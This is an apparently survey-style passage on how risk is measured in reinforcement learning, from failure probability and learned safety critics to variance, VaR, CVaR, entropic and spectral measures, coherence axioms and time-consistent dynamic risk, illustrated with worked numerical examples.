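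Undiscounted failure probability may not distinguish safer policies from riskier ones when a process has no natural end. If one machine fails with probability 0.001 at each step and another with probability 0.0005, their failure probabilities over 100 steps are about 0.095 and 0.049, but without a time limit ρ is 1 for both. *EigenSafe* (2025) makes this objection to methods that estimate the probability of staying safe forever, which is typically zero everywhere unless the system can be made almost surely safe.

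One remedy is to measure risk over a limited number of steps. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) compute the probability of entering an unsafe state within m steps. They assign 1 to unsafe states and 0 to the rest, then work backwards m times, assuming the agent takes the least risky action at each step. Their agent learns the transition probabilities from experience, so they also estimate the variance of its belief about the risk. This lets the agent treat a well-tested action differently from an untested one with the same estimated risk. *RECREG* (2026) uses Q-learning to learn the probability of failure within a fixed horizon directly, and compares it with a threshold before the agent acts.

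Another remedy is to define success as reaching a target. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, estimate the probability that a fixed policy reaches the target before it violates a constraint. The estimate is 1 in the target, 0 in a forbidden state, and elsewhere its expected value at the next state. It needs no discount if the system always eventually reaches the target or a forbidden state.

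Fontanari and colleagues tested whether the target matters by training a network without it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The network classified every state as unsafe, including the 23.6% of states that simulation showed to be safe. Only failures had a fixed value, so nothing prevented the prediction of failure from spreading to every state. Geibel and Wysotzki's harmless end states serve the same purpose as the target, which is why the grid world did not have this problem.

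### Learned safety critics

A table cannot cover a robot with continuous joint angles and camera images. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the risk table with a neural network, the safety critic, which estimates the probability of future failure for each state and action:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ_safe E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Apart from the discount, this is the recursion for ρ. The agent first learns the critic where failures are tolerable, such as in simulation, and then uses it while learning a new task. The critic blocks every action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and the agent chooses among the rest. In simulated navigation, walking and object handling, the method led to substantially fewer safety incidents than standard deep reinforcement learning.

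The estimate depends on the policy that supplied the data. If the data come from an early, reckless policy, even a cautious action seems dangerous because reckless actions follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on data from policies that the critic already restricts. Fontanari and colleagues criticise this circularity, but their alternative avoids it only by assuming that a policy is already available.

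They used their estimate as a shield for Hopper. A fast policy controls the robot until the estimated probability of success falls below 0.99, and then a more careful policy takes over. In 100 runs for each of 11 random seeds, this raised the average success rate from 90.8% to 97.2% at the level of disturbance used in training, and from 83.1% to 91.0% at a higher level. Both results fall short of 99%, so a threshold on the estimated probability does not guarantee that the true probability meets it. The shortfall probably arises because the fast policy brings the robot into states that were rare in the training data.

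Learned critics can underestimate or overestimate risk. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) finds that critics tend to underestimate cost, so dangerous states look safe and attract the agent. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the opposite error in filters that judge safety from a compressed version of a robot's camera images. If the compression makes a safe and an unsafe action look alike, a filter calibrated to rarely accept failures must reject both. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reduced this problem and let the robot reach more goals.

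A filter also needs an alternative to the action it rejects. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a robot policy proposes 16 sequences of ten actions. If a simulation predicts that the first will violate a constraint, the filter simulates the other 15 and runs the one with the fewest predicted violations. With one robot policy, the filter ran a sequence other than the first in 3.6% of decisions on one set of tasks and 4.9% on another.

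### Limits on the whole trajectory

Failure probability equals an expected cost only because an error state ends the episode. Suppose instead that the episode continues after a failure, and that a robot falls in one episode out of 100 and then lies on the floor for 50 steps. Its failure probability is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.5. Requirements on the probability itself, such as "stay safe for the whole episode with probability at least 0.99", are called chance constraints.

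Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to a humanoid robot and a small drone. When they used the failure indicator directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, similarly mention that a cost of either 0 or 1 gives a learning program no information about which way to improve.

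Mestres and colleagues therefore bounded the expected number of unsafe steps instead, and added a small penalty for coming close to the limits. If the expected number is at most δ, the probability of any violation is also at most δ, because every unsafe episode has at least one unsafe step. The converse is false, as the robot on the floor shows, so the rule can reject policies whose probability of violation is at most δ.

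They also discounted the cost, because discounting worked better in practice, and derived how much this weakens the guarantee. The humanoid's ten-second episodes have 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, for example, their formula shows that a nominal limit of 1% guarantees a limit of only about 30%, since violations near the end of the episode hardly count. This is a worst case, and they report that the robots were safer in practice than the theory guarantees.

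In a squatting task, their method had fewer violations than a standard algorithm that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, and performed very similarly. Ordinary training with a penalty did about as well, but only with the right penalty, which varied from task to task and was hard to know in advance. This supports setting a limit on violations instead of a penalty for them, although the experiments do not meet all the assumptions behind the method's guarantees.

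Some failures build up gradually. A battery, for example, may wear out through many small costs, none of which is an error in itself. Lu and Yi require the total discounted cost to stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. The current state alone is not enough to compute this probability, so they include the remaining budget in the state. Exhausting the budget then works like entering an error state, and the probability of a violation again follows a recursion.

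### Failures of different severity

An objection to failure probability is that it counts all failures alike. If a delivery robot's error states include scraping a wall and hitting a pedestrian, a policy that scrapes walls in 5% of episodes has a higher ρ than one that hits pedestrians in 4%.

The simplest approach is to limit the probability of each kind of failure separately, for example to 0.05 for scrapes and 0.0001 for collisions with people. Lu and Yi's formulation allows this. However, if a scrape ends the episode, any collision that would have followed is missing from the data, so the estimated probability of a collision is too low. The episode therefore has to continue after minor failures, and the state has to record that they happened.

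Reachability methods, which come from control engineering, replace the yes-or-no question with a margin. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) uses a safety signal that is positive when the robot violates a constraint and negative when it is safe. The value of a state is the highest signal that will occur from then on. If the value is positive, the robot will fail, and the size of the value measures how badly. If it is negative, the robot will stay safe, and the size measures how close it will come to failing. The value can be computed recursively as the larger of the current signal and the value of the next state.

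In practice this recursion can be slow to learn, because each update passes information about a failure back only one step. On a simulated humanoid walking on flat ground, the standard one-step method gave only 22% of the possible warning time before a failure, while Chen and colleagues' method, which looks many steps ahead, gave nearly 100%. On the physical robot the figures were 62% and 81%, so the advantage was much smaller with noisy sensors.

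Many older reachability methods also assume the worst possible disturbance at every step. Fontanari and colleagues give a simple example in which this assumption makes the target unreachable from any state outside it, even though the policy reaches it with high probability from many states under random noise. Assuming the worst case is appropriate against an opponent, but for ordinary wind or friction it discards the information that ρ provides.

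Someone also has to choose a scale for the margin. In Chen and colleagues' collision task, any contact with a thrown ball has a signal of 1, whether the ball brushes the robot or hits it hard, and the same scale has to cover a loss of balance. Putting different harms on one scale requires a judgement much like setting a penalty.

The failure probability ρ does not depend on how much damage a failure does, even when the return measures that damage. If Fast's crash became five times rarer and five times worse, ρ would fall from 0.05 to 0.01.

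## Risk as the spread or the bad tail of the return

A policy can produce a bad outcome without entering an error state. If an investor buys shares just before prices fall, no limit is broken and the episode continues, but the return is poor. For problems like this, many researchers measure risk from the return distribution, which shows how large the losses are as well as how often they occur.

Two other distributions mentioned earlier, here called Mild and Extreme, have the same mean as Fast, 8.5. Mild returns 7 or 10 with equal probability. Extreme returns 10 with probability 0.99 and −140 with probability 0.01. Most people would want a measure of risk to distinguish these three, but the standard measures do so in very different ways.

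### Variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the return from its mean:

Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²]

Fast's return is 1.5 above its mean with probability 0.95 and 28.5 below it with probability 0.05, so its variance is 0.95 × 1.5² + 0.05 × 28.5² = 42.75. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same unit as the return. It is about 6.5 for Fast, 1.5 for Mild and about 14.9 for Extreme.

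Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derived a recursion for the variance of a fixed policy. The shortest proof, which he credits to Daniel Heyman, uses a general rule: the variance of a quantity equals the variance of its conditional mean plus the mean of its conditional variance. The return from state s is r + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next state s′. Once r and s′ are known, the mean of this sum is r + γV(s′). Its variance is γ²σ²(s′), where σ²(s′) is the variance of the return from s′, because adding a constant does not change a variance and multiplying by γ multiplies it by γ². Therefore

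σ²(s) = Var[r + γV(s′)] + γ² E[σ²(s′)]

This has the form of the Bellman equation, with the uncertainty that the next step resolves in place of the reward and γ² in place of γ.

In Sobel's numerical example, γ is 0.5 and the agent waits in a state that earns nothing. At each step it moves to a state worth 20 with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays. The value of waiting is V = 0.5 × (0.2 × 20 + 0.8V), or about 3.33. The next state is worth either 20 or 3.33, which makes the first term of the recursion about 11.11. The variance solves σ² = 11.11 + 0.25 × 0.8σ², which gives 13.89 and a standard deviation of about 3.7. The agent could instead take a guaranteed income worth 3. Waiting has a mean 0.33 higher than that, but its standard deviation is larger than its mean.

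A learning program can estimate the variance in at least two ways. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) uses one linear equation for the mean return and another for the mean of the squared return, then subtracts the square of the mean return from the mean of the squared return. For Fast, the variance is 115 − 8.5² = 42.75. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) uses the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the difference between the agent's estimates of the return after and before a step. If the values are correct, the average of δ² equals the first term in Sobel's recursion, so the program can learn the variance as an ordinary value function with δ² as its reward. Neither method finds the policy with the best balance of mean and variance, which Sobel showed to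 be a harder problem.

### Where variance misleads

Variance counts deviations above the mean the same as deviations below it. A policy that returns 8 with probability 0.95 and 38 with probability 0.05 has a variance of 42.75, the same as Fast's. It never returns less than Steady and sometimes returns far more. But if an engineer scores policies by the mean minus a tenth of the variance, this policy scores 9.5 − 4.3 = 5.2 and ranks below Steady, which scores 8.

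Variance can also be lowest where the danger is greatest. *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) describes a gambler who wins or loses $1 with equal probability in each round and must stop when the money runs out. It defines risk as the probability of bankruptcy within k rounds. With k = 10, a gambler who starts with $1 has about a 75% chance of bankruptcy, and the variance of the winnings is about 4.2. A gambler who starts with $11 cannot go bankrupt in ten rounds, but the variance is 10. The variance is lower for the first gambler because bankruptcy often ends the game early, so a limit on variance would favour starting with $1 over starting with $11.

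The measured risk also depends on which quantity's variance is used. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) compares a cost that is always 0 with one that alternates between 100 and −100. Both have a long-run average of 0 with no randomness, so only the variance of the cost per step distinguishes them. That difference would matter to someone who has to pay each bill as it arrives, but might not matter to someone who settles the account once a year.

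### Value at risk

The value at risk ignores good surprises by looking only at a low quantile:

VaR_α(G) = the smallest x for which P(G ≤ x) ≥ α

Fast's VaR at α = 5% is −20, because 5% of its episodes return −20. At α = 6%, its VaR is 10. Raising α from 5% to 6% therefore moves Fast from the worst of the three example policies to the best.

The jump occurs because VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes below the quantile are. At 5%, Mild has a VaR of 7 and Extreme has a VaR of 10, so Extreme looks safer. It would look just as safe if its crash meant a loss of a million. The advantage of VaR is that it is easy to interpret. Prashanth and Fu give the example of a traffic planner who wants to be 99% sure that a delay stays below an hour. They also note that financial firms use VaR to determine the level of assets they need to cover a potential loss.

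### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over the whole bad tail instead of reading off its edge:

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(G) du

At α = 0.05, the tail of Fast contains only crashes, so its CVaR is −20. At α = 0.1, half of the tail is crashes and half is ordinary episodes, so the CVaR is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = −5.

Some texts define CVaR as the average of the outcomes strictly worse than the VaR, as Prashanth and Fu do for costs. This definition is correct for a continuous distribution, but for Fast at 10% it gives −20 instead of −5. Only the crashes fall below the VaR of 10, and they make up only half of the 10% tail.

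Most algorithms use another formula, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced in 2000. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, state it for returns:

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b + (1/α) E[min(G − b, 0)] }

The formula starts with a target b and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/α. For Fast at α = 0.1, a target of 0 gives −10 and a target of 12 gives −23. The best target is 10, which is also the VaR, and it gives 10 + 10 × 0.05 × (−30) = −5. For any fixed b, the expression is an ordinary expected utility that penalises only shortfalls. An algorithm can therefore search for the best policy for each target and then for the best target, provided the state includes the reward collected so far.

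*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) shows how much this kind of caution can reduce the average return. In its simulated driving task, a fast car reaches the goal sooner but sometimes incurs a large penalty. A standard algorithm drove as fast as possible, with a mean return of 79.8 and a CVaR at 10% of 15.6. The paper's algorithm, which maximises the CVaR, stayed below the risky speed, and its mean and CVaR were both 48.0. Its mean return was about 40% lower than the standard algorithm's, but its average over the worst tenth of returns was about three times as high.

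They also tested an earlier cautious method, which approximates the return distribution by a Gaussian. It drove as fast as the standard algorithm and had a CVaR of 15.8. A Gaussian fits rare, large penalties poorly. For example, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as Fast's return has a CVaR at 5% of about −5, whereas Fast's is −20.

CVaR does not depend on returns above the α-quantile. A policy that crashed and returned −20 in every episode would have the same CVaR at 5% as Fast. Extreme does too, because its worst 5% of episodes average (0.01 × (−140) + 0.04 × 10)/0.05 = −20. Only a smaller α distinguishes Extreme from Fast. At 1%, Fast's CVaR is still −20, while Extreme's is −140.

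Di Castro and colleagues also use the gambler example to argue against VaR and CVaR. Their objection is fair if the return is the gambler's winnings. The worst 5% of outcomes then average −$1 for the gambler who starts with $1 and about −$6.50 for the one who starts with $11, so CVaR rates the poorer gambler as safer. If the return is the money left at the end, the averages are $0 and about $4.50, and CVaR correctly rates the richer gambler as safer. The problem is mainly the choice of variable. Variance cannot be defended in this way, because it is the same for winnings and final wealth.

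### The entropic risk measure

VaR and CVaR both need a cut-off between the bad tail and the rest. The entropic risk measure instead uses every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more influence:

ERM_β(G) = −(1/β) log E[e^(−βG)]

It comes from the exponential utility function, which Howard and Matheson applied to Markov decision processes in 1972. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, explain it as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that is worth as much to the person as the gamble. For Fast at β = 0.1,

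E[e^(−0.1G)] = 0.95 × e^(−1) + 0.05 × e² ≈ 0.719

so the measure is −10 × log 0.719, or about 3.3. A person with this β would exchange Fast for any guaranteed return above 3.3, and so prefers Steady's 8 by a wide margin. Fast drops below Steady once β exceeds about 0.02. As β approaches 0, the measure approaches the mean, and as β grows without limit, it approaches the worst possible return.

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) point out in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* that there is no consensus on the sign of β. A positive β means caution in their formula and in the one above, but a negative β means caution in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025). An engineer following the second convention who put β = −0.1 into the formula above would get about 9.5 for Fast and rank it above both Steady and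 Silent.

*RASR* (2022) gives a useful link to variance. If the return is Gaussian, the entropic measure is exactly

E[G] − (β/2) Var(G)

For other distributions the formula is an approximation that holds when β is small. At β = 0.01 it gives 8.29 for Fast, close to the exact 8.27. At β = 0.1 it gives 6.4, nearly twice the exact 3.3, because it doesn't capture how lopsided Fast's distribution is. The exact entropic measure does capture this, which is an argument for using it over variance. The policy that returns 8 or 38 has the same variance as Fast, but its entropic value at β = 0.1 is about 8.5, above Steady's.

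Choosing β is difficult. Prashanth and Fu suggest limiting the variance instead, because in many applications the limit is more intuitive. The choice matters a lot when disasters are extreme, as the comparison below shows.

| Measure | Mild | Fast | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| VaR at 5% | 7 | −20 | 10 |
| CVaR at 5% | 7 | −20 | −20 |
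| CVaR at 1% | 7 | −20 | −140 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 8.4 | 3.3 | −93.9 |

At β = 0.1, a 1% chance of −140 is as bad as a guaranteed return of about −94. Few people who would accept 3.3 in exchange for Fast would also consider these equally bad, so a β that seems reasonable for moderate losses can be extreme for large ones.

The entropic value at risk, EVaR, replaces β with a tail level α, as in CVaR. Su, Hau and colleagues, in *Risk-averse Total-reward Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

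EVaR_α(G) = sup over β > 0 of { ERM_β(G) + (log α)/β }

Since α is below 1, the second term is negative. Increasing β moves this term toward zero but lowers the first term, and EVaR uses the β that gives the highest total. For Fast, EVaR is −20 at 5%, like CVaR, but about −16.6 at 10%, where CVaR is −5. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level, so it is the more cautious of the two.

### Reweighting the outcomes

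CVaR gives equal weight to every outcome in the tail and none to the rest. Spectral risk measures allow the weight to fall gradually. In Moghimi and Ku's formula,

SRM_φ(G) = ∫₀¹ VaR_u(G) φ(u) du

the spectrum φ(u) is the weight on the quantile at level u. It is never negative, it never rises as u increases, and it integrates to 1, so worse outcomes always count at least as much as better ones. If φ is 1 everywhere, the result is the mean. If φ is 1/α up to α and 0 above it, the result is CVaR.

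For Fast, every spectral measure reduces to 10 − 30w, where w is the total weight on the worst 5% of outcomes. The mean has w = 0.05, which gives 8.5. CVaR at 10% has w = 0.5, which gives −5. An equal mixture of the two has w = 0.275, which gives 1.75. Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, and a mixture that includes the mean takes account of the ordinary episodes that CVaR ignores. However, a spectral measure requires the user to choose a whole weighting curve instead of one number.

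Reweighting is simple once a program has learned the quantiles of the return. Armengol Urpí and colleagues draw quantile levels at random and average the returns at those levels. Drawing the levels uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the mean, and drawing them uniformly between 0 and 0.1 gives CVaR at 10%. They call such a change of weights a distortion. The weights need not fall as outcomes improve, so some distortion measures are not consistently cautious.

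Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed to describe how people actually choose, uses weights of this kind. It divides outcomes into gains and losses relative to a reference point and treats each side separately. Prashanth and Fu write it as

C(G) = ∫₀^∞ w⁺(P(u⁺(G) > z)) dz − ∫₀^∞ w⁻(P(u⁻(G) > z)) dz

The functions u⁺ and u⁻ measure how much a gain pleases and a loss hurts. The functions w⁺ and w⁻ convert real probabilities into perceived ones, typically raising small probabilities and lowering large ones. If these functions leave the sizes of gains and losses and their probabilities unchanged, each integral is an ordinary average and C(G) is the mean.

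Suppose a person perceives a probability of 0.05 as 0.1 and one of 0.95 as 0.8, and values gains and losses at face value. Fast is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 6 to this person, who therefore prefers Steady. But the same person values a 5% chance of winning 20 at 2, although its mean is 1. Overweighting rare events leads people to buy lottery tickets as well as insurance. Modeling this tendency helps an engineer predict how passengers will feel about a self-driving car, but it is a weak basis for deciding how safe the car should be.

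The result also depends on the reference point. If every return rises by 20, Fast no longer involves a loss, but its value rises by only 18, to 0.8 × 30 = 24.

### The coherence axioms

Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed a standard for such measures in 1999. A measure is coherent if it satisfies four axioms. Two of them, monotonicity and translation invariance, came up earlier. The other two are:

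- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling every return doubles the number, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- *Superadditivity*: the number for the sum of two returns is at least the sum of their separate numbers.

Mortensen and Talebi call the last axiom sub-additivity because they state the axioms for a number that rises with risk. Under either name, it means that pooling two risks never produces more than their sum.

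| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Homogeneous | Superadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus a multiple of variance | no | yes | no | no |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR and other spectral measures | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic, β > 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Two independent copies of Fast show why VaR fails. At 6%, each copy has a VaR of 10, which adds up to 20. But the probability that at least one of them crashes is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, which exceeds 6%, so the VaR of their total is −10. A company that tested each robot by VaR could therefore approve every one even if the fleet as a whole would fail the same test. CVaR at 6% is −15 for each copy, which adds up to −30, but the CVaR of their total is about −11, so pooling improves it.

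The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous. If all of Fast's returns double, its entropic value at β = 0.1 falls from 3.3 to −10.5, whereas homogeneity requires it to rise to 6.6. An engineer who changes the unit of reward therefore has to change β as well. If the stakes have really doubled, though, more caution may be sensible, since a company that can survive one loss may not survive another twice as large. EVaR is homogeneous because it optimizes over all values of β, and rescaling the returns only changes which β is optimal.

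Researchers disagree on how much coherence matters. Di Castro and colleagues argue that a risk function can be useful without being coherent, and they fit one to simulated bankruptcies instead of choosing it in advance. They describe coherent risk as a generalisation of both variance and CVaR, but variance violates monotonicity, one of the axioms in their definition of coherence. Monotonicity is the hardest axiom to give up, because someone using a measure without it can end up rejecting a policy for occasionally doing better. Superadditivity matters more to someone who runs many systems or holds many investments than to the operator of a single machine.

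### Weighting the learning errors

All the measures so far start from the return. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, instead change how the agent learns from each step. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent moves its estimate up or down in proportion to the temporal-difference error δ. Neuneier and Mihatsch first multiply the error by

1 − κ if δ is positive, and 1 + κ if δ is negative

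where κ lies between −1 and 1. With a positive κ, disappointments count for more than pleasant surprises, so the estimates settle below the mean.

If Fast's return arrives in a single step, the estimate q settles where the weighted errors balance:

(1 − κ) × 0.95 × (10 − q) = (1 + κ) × 0.05 × (q + 20)

The solution is 8.5 at κ = 0, about 5.9 at κ = 0.5 and −5 at κ = 0.9, and it approaches −20 as κ approaches 1. In a longer task, the agent applies the weights at every step, so the method is closer to a dynamic risk measure than to a measure of the whole return.

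Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the method on an artificial share price that tends to rise but becomes more likely to crash the higher it gets. At κ = 0.9 the agent bought shares in only five cases, and an agent that considered only the worst case never bought any, because a fall was always possible. In 10,000 simulated runs from a starting point where a crash was likely, agents with κ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4 had fewer losses than the ordinary agent. The distribution of gains hardly changed, whereas a penalty on variance would have counted against the gains too.

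The method needs no additional state variables, and with a table of values it converges under the usual conditions, although more slowly as κ approaches 1 or −1. Neuneier and Mihatsch considered this an advantage over exponential utilities, for which they thought no model-free learning algorithm was possible. Su and colleagues have since published model-free algorithms for the entropic measure and EVaR, for undiscounted returns.

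The main weakness is that κ is hard to interpret. At κ = 0.9, a negative error counts 19 times as much as a positive one, but Geibel and Wysotzki object that no explicit formula gives the effect of κ on the value function. A user can't say what κ = 0.9 means for a long episode, as they could for a CVaR of −5 at 10%. A later paper with the same name, *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, replaces the two weights with a utility function of the error, which in effect changes both the rewards and the transition probabilities. With suitable utility functions, the agents behave as prospect theory predicts, with different attitudes to gains and losses.

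### The dispute over Silent

Silent's return is always 9, so its variance is 0 and its VaR, CVaR, entropic measure and EVaR are all 9 at every level of caution. It ranks first of the three policies by CVaR at 5% but last by failure probability.

Geibel and Wysotzki defend failure probability by arguing that some dangers depend on the state rather than the return. For example, a tank level can leave its permitted range, or a robot can end up inside an obstacle, whatever the return. They distinguish failure probability from downside risk in finance, which is the chance that the return falls below the mean or some other target.

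Those who measure risk from the return can reply, as defenders of the expected return do, that the problem is Silent's reward. If the engineer subtracts 20 for entering an error state, Silent returns 9 with probability 0.8 and −11 with probability 0.2, and Steady is the best of the three by CVaR at both 10% and 20%. Measuring the return also suits the investor, who has losses of every size and no natural error state.

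But even with the corrected return, whether Silent or Fast is riskier depends on α as well as on the penalty. At α = 10%, Silent's CVaR is −11 and Fast's is −15, because a crash now gives Fast a return of −40. At α = 20%, Silent's is still −11 and Fast's is −2.5. Neither policy's CVaR reflects that Silent fails four times as often as Fast.

Applying CVaR to failures adds no information beyond the failure probability ρ. If an episode counts as 1 when it fails and 0 when it does not, the average over the worst 10% of episodes is 0.5 for Fast and 1 for Silent, which is ρ/α capped at 1. Since ρ fully determines the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome, every measure that depends only on the distribution is a function of ρ. The choice between variance, CVaR and the entropic measure therefore matters to the investor, whose losses differ in size, but not to a plant engineer who cares only whether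 the vessel bursts.

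## Risk judged again at every step

CVaR and most other measures of the return are computed once, from the start of an episode. An agent that acts over many steps can reassess the risk partway through, and the second assessment may contradict the first.

Suppose the return depends on two fair coin flips. If the first is heads, the return is 8 or 4, depending on the second. If the first is tails, the return is 6 or 2, but the agent can take a guaranteed 2.5 instead of flipping again. The agent judges risk by CVaR at 50%, the average of the worst half of outcomes. If it plans to refuse the 2.5, the returns 8, 6, 4 and 2 are equally likely, and the CVaR is (2 + 4)/2 = 3. If it plans to accept, the worst half of outcomes are all 2.5, so the CVaR is 2.5. It therefore plans to refuse. But if the first flip is tails and the agent judges the risk again, refusing now has a CVaR of 2, the worse of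 the two remaining returns, so it accepts the 2.5. The agent ends up following the plan it rejected at the start, which also has a lower mean return, 4.25 instead of 5.

Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, report that critics regard such reversals as a mark of irrational behaviour. The remedy is to use a measure today that the decision-maker will still endorse tomorrow. Write Mₜ(X) for the risk-adjusted value at time t of a final return X, given what the agent knows by then. The measure is time-consistent if

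Mₜ₊₁(X) ≥ Mₜ₊₁(Y) in every situation that can arise at t + 1 implies Mₜ(X) ≥ Mₜ(Y)

CVaR fails this test in the example. After heads, accepting is worth as much as refusing, and after tails it is worth more, but at the start it is worth less.

As Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) show in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, time consistency is equivalent to a recursion:

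Mₜ(X) = Mₜ(Mₜ₊₁(X))

To derive the recursion, let Y be a payment of Mₜ₊₁(X), fixed at t + 1. X and Y then have the same value in every situation at t + 1, so a time-consistent measure must also give them the same value at t. Conversely, if the recursion holds and X is at least as good as Z in every situation at t + 1, monotonicity implies that X is also at least as good as Z at t.

### A second Bellman equation

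Andrzej Ruszczyński applied this recursion to Markov decision processes in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). A dynamic risk measure applies a one-step measure M to the next reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state. For a policy with one fixed action per state, the ordinary and the risk-adjusted Bellman equations are

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

V(s) = M[r + γV(s′)]

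To find the best policy, the agent chooses the action with the highest right-hand side in each state. It doesn't need to remember how it got there, because the distribution of r + γV(s′) depends only on the current state and action. Rewards already collected add the same constant to every option, which by translation invariance doesn't change their order. By monotonicity, a better action in a later state never lowers the value of an earlier state, so the agent can work backwards from the end.

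In the coin example, the situation after tails is worth 2.5 because the agent will accept, and the situation after heads is worth 4. The worst half of these two values is 2.5. The agent plans to accept and later does so. Refusing was better under static CVaR only because of the 8 and the 4, which are impossible after tails.

With γ below 1, repeated updates converge, as they do for ordinary values. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that this requires only monotonicity and translation invariance. If the policy picks actions at random, the designer must also decide whether M covers that randomness. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, average over the actions instead, because a cautious agent that counted its own exploration as risk might stop exploring.

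### How much consistency is worth

In the example, a consistent agent has a lower mean and a lower CVaR, measured from the start, than an agent that could commit in advance to refusing. A person or a firm may be unable to make such a commitment, but an engineer can program the policy in advance. The case for a dynamic measure is stronger where people will review the decisions as events unfold. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) applies one to hedging, in which a neural network trades to offset the risk of a financial contract.

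Whether a policy is time-consistent also depends on the measures used to judge risk at later steps. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) start from a policy that no other policy uniformly beats and construct later risk measures that make it time-consistent. These measures depend on the policy as well as on probability distributions, so few people would choose them for their own sake. But consistency alone is a weak reason to prefer a policy if suitable measures can make so many policies consistent.

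Shapiro and Li add that a policy that is optimal for a nested objective, which applies a measure within a measure, may still not be time-consistent if the measure is insensitive to some improvements. In the coin example, the nested value at the start is the lower of the values after heads and after tails. If the agent threw away 1 after heads, the value there would fall from 4 to 3, but the value at the start would still be 2.5. Choosing the best action in every state, including those that don't affect the starting value, avoids this problem.

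### The same returns, two values

Without the offer of 2.5, the agent has no decision to make. If a single draw determines whether the return is 8, 6, 4 or 2, the CVaR at 50% is 3. If the two coin flips determine it, the value is 4 after heads and 2 after tails, so the nested value at the start is 2. The return has the same distribution in both cases. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives a similar example with costs, where the static CVaR is 3 and the dynamic CVaR is 4.

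The first main objection to dynamic measures is that they generally lack law invariance, so their value can't be computed from the distribution of returns alone. In an undiscounted problem, two policies with the same return distribution can have different values because of when the agent learns its return, regardless of when it receives the reward. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) proves that the nested value stays the same if the whole reward arrives at the end of the episode.

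Beiglböck and colleagues reply that the timing of information is part of the risk. They replace law invariance with adapted law invariance, which requires two risks to have the same value only when their distributions match and information about them arrives in the same way. This is reasonable when early news is useful, for example to an investor who can still sell. It is less convincing for the two coin flips, because nobody can act between them. Delaying the single draw until the second step would not change its value of 3. The value falls only because the uncertainty resolves in two stages, and the number of stages can depend on the time step an engineer chose for the model.

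The entropic risk measure avoids the problem when returns are undiscounted. At β = 0.1 it gives the same value, about 4.75, for the single draw and for the two flips. Kupper and Schachermayer proved for an infinite horizon that, under fairly general conditions, it is the only family that avoids the problem. Its limits are the mean and the worst case. Beiglböck and colleagues show that the result already holds with two periods. Grand-Clément notes that if the measure must also be coherent, only the mean and the worst case remain.

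### Caution that compounds

The second objection is that a dynamic measure can become more extreme as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent wins or loses 1 with equal probability in each of ten rounds. The average of the worst half of total returns is about −2.5. The nested CVaR at 50% is −10 because it counts every round as a loss, which happens in one episode out of 1,024.

Managers told Iancu and colleagues that they felt measuring risk again at every step could be "overly conservative". Applying VaR repeatedly, for example, gives an extreme quantile of numbers that are already extreme quantiles. The managers also found the results hard to interpret, since a nested CVaR at 50% isn't the average of the worst half of anything they could observe at the end of an episode.

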